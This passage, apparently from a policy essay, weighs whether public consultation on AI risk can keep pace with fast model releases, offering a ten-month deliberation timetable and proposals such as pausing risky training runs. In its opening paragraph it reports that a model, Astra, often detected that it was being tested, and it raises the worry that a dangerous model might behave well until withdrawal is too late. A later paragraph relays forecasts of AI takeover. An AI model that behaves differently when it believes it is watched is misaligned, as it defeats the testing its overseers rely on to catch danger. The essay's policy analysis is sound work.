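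The value of withdrawal therefore depends on how early people get a warning. If a project carries a risk r of catastrophe, and q is the chance that a warning comes early enough for people to stop it, the remaining risk is r × (1 − q). With a 10% risk, an 80% chance of a timely warning reduces it to 2%, while a 20% chance reduces it only to 8%. Recent tests give reason to worry that q is low. According to Rodriguez, Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, so a dangerous model might behave well until it was too late to withdraw. The people at risk should know before they first consent that, for some steps, they would have a right to withdraw but no real chance to use it.

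### Ten months of deliberation at the present pace

A well-run national decision would take at least ten months. The timetable below starts in January 2027 and optimistically assumes that a legislature cooperates at once. It compares each stage with Anthropic's release pace in autumn 2026, when the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and the Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models 48 days later.

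| Period in 2027 | Work towards a public decision | Further releases by the end, at one every 48 days |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | Draft the question, choose witnesses, select assembly members by lot | 1 |
| March to May | The assembly hears evidence and votes | 3 |
| June and July | Legislators write the ballot proposal and test whether people understand it | 4 |
| August to early November | Campaign and referendum | 6 |

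A single gap between releases is a weak basis for a forecast, and the table covers only one company. The table may still understate the problem. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at the rate METR estimated, about twice the earlier one, ten months would bring as much progress on well-specified tasks as 20 months did before. The evidence the assembly heard in March could be out of date by the vote in November. A 60-day waiting period would provide about four months by Gould and Bostock's estimate, enough time for the assembly but not for the referendum.

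Some people fear that even ten months is too long. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks it unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass a point of no return in 2027. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. A public process is a poor safeguard if it works only when such forecasts are wrong, even though many experts would call them alarmist.

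A government could consult the public faster if it prepared in advance. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan warn that slowing AI could delay cures and other large benefits, but they recommend cheap preparations now in case the risks turn out to be serious. Officials could keep a trained assembly on call and ask people in advance which capabilities should trigger a halt. The most dangerous training runs could then stop for ten months while ordinary AI products stayed on sale. Cambridge tried a similar approach in 1976, when it paused the riskier gene-splicing experiments.
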